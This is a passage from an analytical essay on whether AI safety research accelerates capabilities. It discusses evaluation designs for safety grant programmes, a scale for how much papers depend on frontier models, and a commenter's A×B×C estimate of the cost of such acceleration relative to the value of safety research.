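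*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traces research funding further, to patents held by private companies. Quirks in the NIH's funding rules had given some research areas more money than others with similarly rated applications. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 additional private-sector patents. This is closer to what we would want to learn from tracing safety research, because it follows funding into commercial use and covers a whole area, including people who never received a grant. It also shows that research funding can have an effect overall even though its effect on individual applicants is small.

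Neither figure transfers to the Superalignment Fast Grants. Their $10 million budget happens to match the amount in the second study, but patents in biotechnology are a poor guide to benchmark scores in AI. Only the designs carry over, and they would need data that OpenAI does not appear to have published:

- reviewers' scores or rankings, at least for applicants near the cut-off
- the final decisions, including any that departed from the ranking
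- the amount, date and research direction of each award
- enough identifying information to find the later papers of funded and rejected applicants

The last item is the most sensitive, since rejected applicants may not want anyone to know they applied. OpenAI could give the records to an independent evaluator who publishes only totals. If the reviewers never scored or ranked the applications, the design won't work whatever OpenAI releases, because it needs a cutoff with applicants on either side to compare.

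Even with the data, an evaluator could detect only large effects in a programme with 50 grantees. Suppose the evaluator compared 20 applicants who narrowly won funding with 20 who narrowly missed it, and about half of each group later published a paper that capability researchers used. The difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Comparing all 50 grantees with the 50 best rejected applicants would reduce this to about 20 points, but it would include people who were further from the funding cutoff and less alike. Pooling several safety funders' records would work better.

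### A scale for dependence

A 2026 analysis of AI safety research examined the reverse question of how far safety results depend on advances in capabilities. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each central result depended on frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. There was enough evidence to score 477 of the 521. The scale can easily be reversed for a citation trace, as the last column of the table suggests.

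| Score | Meaning in the 2026 analysis | Share of 477 | Version for a capability paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs no experiments on AI models | 12.4% | Takes nothing from the safety paper |
| 2 | Models below the frontier are enough | 52.0% | Uses the safety paper, but an older method would have been enough |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the main result also holds without them | 32.9% | The safety paper improved the result, but the main claim also holds without it |
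| 4 | Main result needs a frontier model | 2.7% | Main claim needs the safety paper's idea |

Only 13 contributions received the top score. The share that received it was higher among the most cited quarter, at 7.3%. The author warns that the results are descriptive and do not estimate the causal effect of capability progress, and the same warning would apply to the reversed scale. A coder who gives a paper a 4 is judging from its text that the work could not have been done otherwise, without having seen what would have happened.

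The scale is least reliable at the boundary between 2 and 3. The author scored ten papers by hand and matched the model on five. The other five differed by one level, always across this boundary, and the model usually gave the higher score. When the author reworded the instructions to favour one side or the other on a sample of 100 papers, the share scored 3 ranged from 30% to 40%, while the share scored 4 ranged only from 0% to 5%. The finding that few papers score 4 is therefore more reliable than the split between 2 and 3.

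A stricter rule would help with the reversed version. A capability paper should get a 3 only if an ablation, or a comparison with an older method under the same conditions, shows that the safety paper's idea made a difference. *B-STaR* and *Generative Verifiers* would then get a 2, as would the Nemotron-4 report, which has no such comparison.

### How large the cost could be

Suppose safety research does speed up capabilities somewhat. Whether that should worry anyone depends on how the cost compares with the benefit. A comment in the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* offers a simple estimate:

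cost of capability gains / value of safety research ≈ A × B × C

*A* is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety. The comment's estimate is 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly that work is defined. *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore the side effects of their work, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The comment's guess is 10%. *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The comment's guess is 10.

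The reasoning, with *A* at 10%, is that safety researchers produce one month of safety progress each month. If they all worked on capabilities instead, they would produce about a tenth of that month's capability progress. Their safety work produces a tenth of that as a side effect, or about 1% of a month's capability progress. A month of capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm from the side effect equals about 10% of the benefit of the safety work. With *A* at 1%, the harm is about 1% of the benefit.

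| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 10% | 1% | 10% |
| B = 100% | 10% | 100% |
| B = 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

The commenter's own figure is near 1%, partly because capability research accounts for perhaps less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. More computing power and experience with products also contribute. The commenter adds that giving up 30% of possible safety projects to avoid risky topics would reduce the field's output by more than 30%, because everyone would crowd into the remaining projects.

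The commenter considers *B* the most important disagreement. According to the commenter, other people in the safety community seem to put *B* closer to 100%, and sometimes closer to 1,000% for good alignment work. In the commenter's view, side effects become worth thinking about at 100% and a major consideration in choosing projects at 1,000%.

One reason for a high *B* is that safety researchers may supply unusually valuable ideas. On this view, they think harder than most about what very advanced AI would look like and look for designs more interesting than larger models. RLHF is the usual example, since safety researchers did much of the early work and every major chatbot company came to depend on methods like it. Others reply that clever ideas from anyone have mattered less than spending more on bigger models. They argue that if people concerned about safety did accelerate AI, it was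 mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which was a deliberate advance in capabilities and not a side effect of safety work.

A broader argument is that almost any safety advance speeds up AI, because companies quickly adopt whatever makes a system do what its users want. Better products bring in money, and better internal tools help developers build the next system. Weak-to-strong methods would fit this pattern if they work, since they would make models more useful wherever correct labels are scarce. But the argument is about how often safety work speeds up capabilities, and *B* also depends on how much, so *B* could still be 10% even if every safety paper sped them up a little.

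A citation trace can help estimate the published part of *B* by comparing the capability gains that later papers obtained from safety papers with those they obtained from ordinary capability papers of the same date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 capability papers used methods from 30 safety papers, with an average gain of one point, or 0.4 points per safety paper. Thirty matched capability papers led to 60 such uses with an average gain of two points, or four points per paper. If both kinds of paper took about the same amount of work, *B* would be 10%.

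The result depends on how soon other people would have had the same ideas. If they would have supplied the safety papers' ideas after four months but the capability papers' ideas only after eight, the figures become 1.6 and 32 point-months per paper, and *B* falls to 5%. If the safety papers' ideas would have taken longer to replace than the capability papers' ideas, *B* would rise. The argument that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas is partly a claim that other people would take longer to come up with them, so dated timelines like the one for verifiers are evidence about it.

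A trace can't estimate *A*, which takes a count of researchers, or *C*, which depends on how dangerous one thinks faster progress is. Its estimate of *B* would apply only to the kind of work it traced. Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard papers report success as higher accuracy, so capability teams probably find them more useful than most safety research, and an estimate based on them would be too high for the field as a whole. But the estimate could also be too low if most of the acceleration came from one or two ideas as influential as RLHF, because a sample of 30 safety papers would probably miss them.
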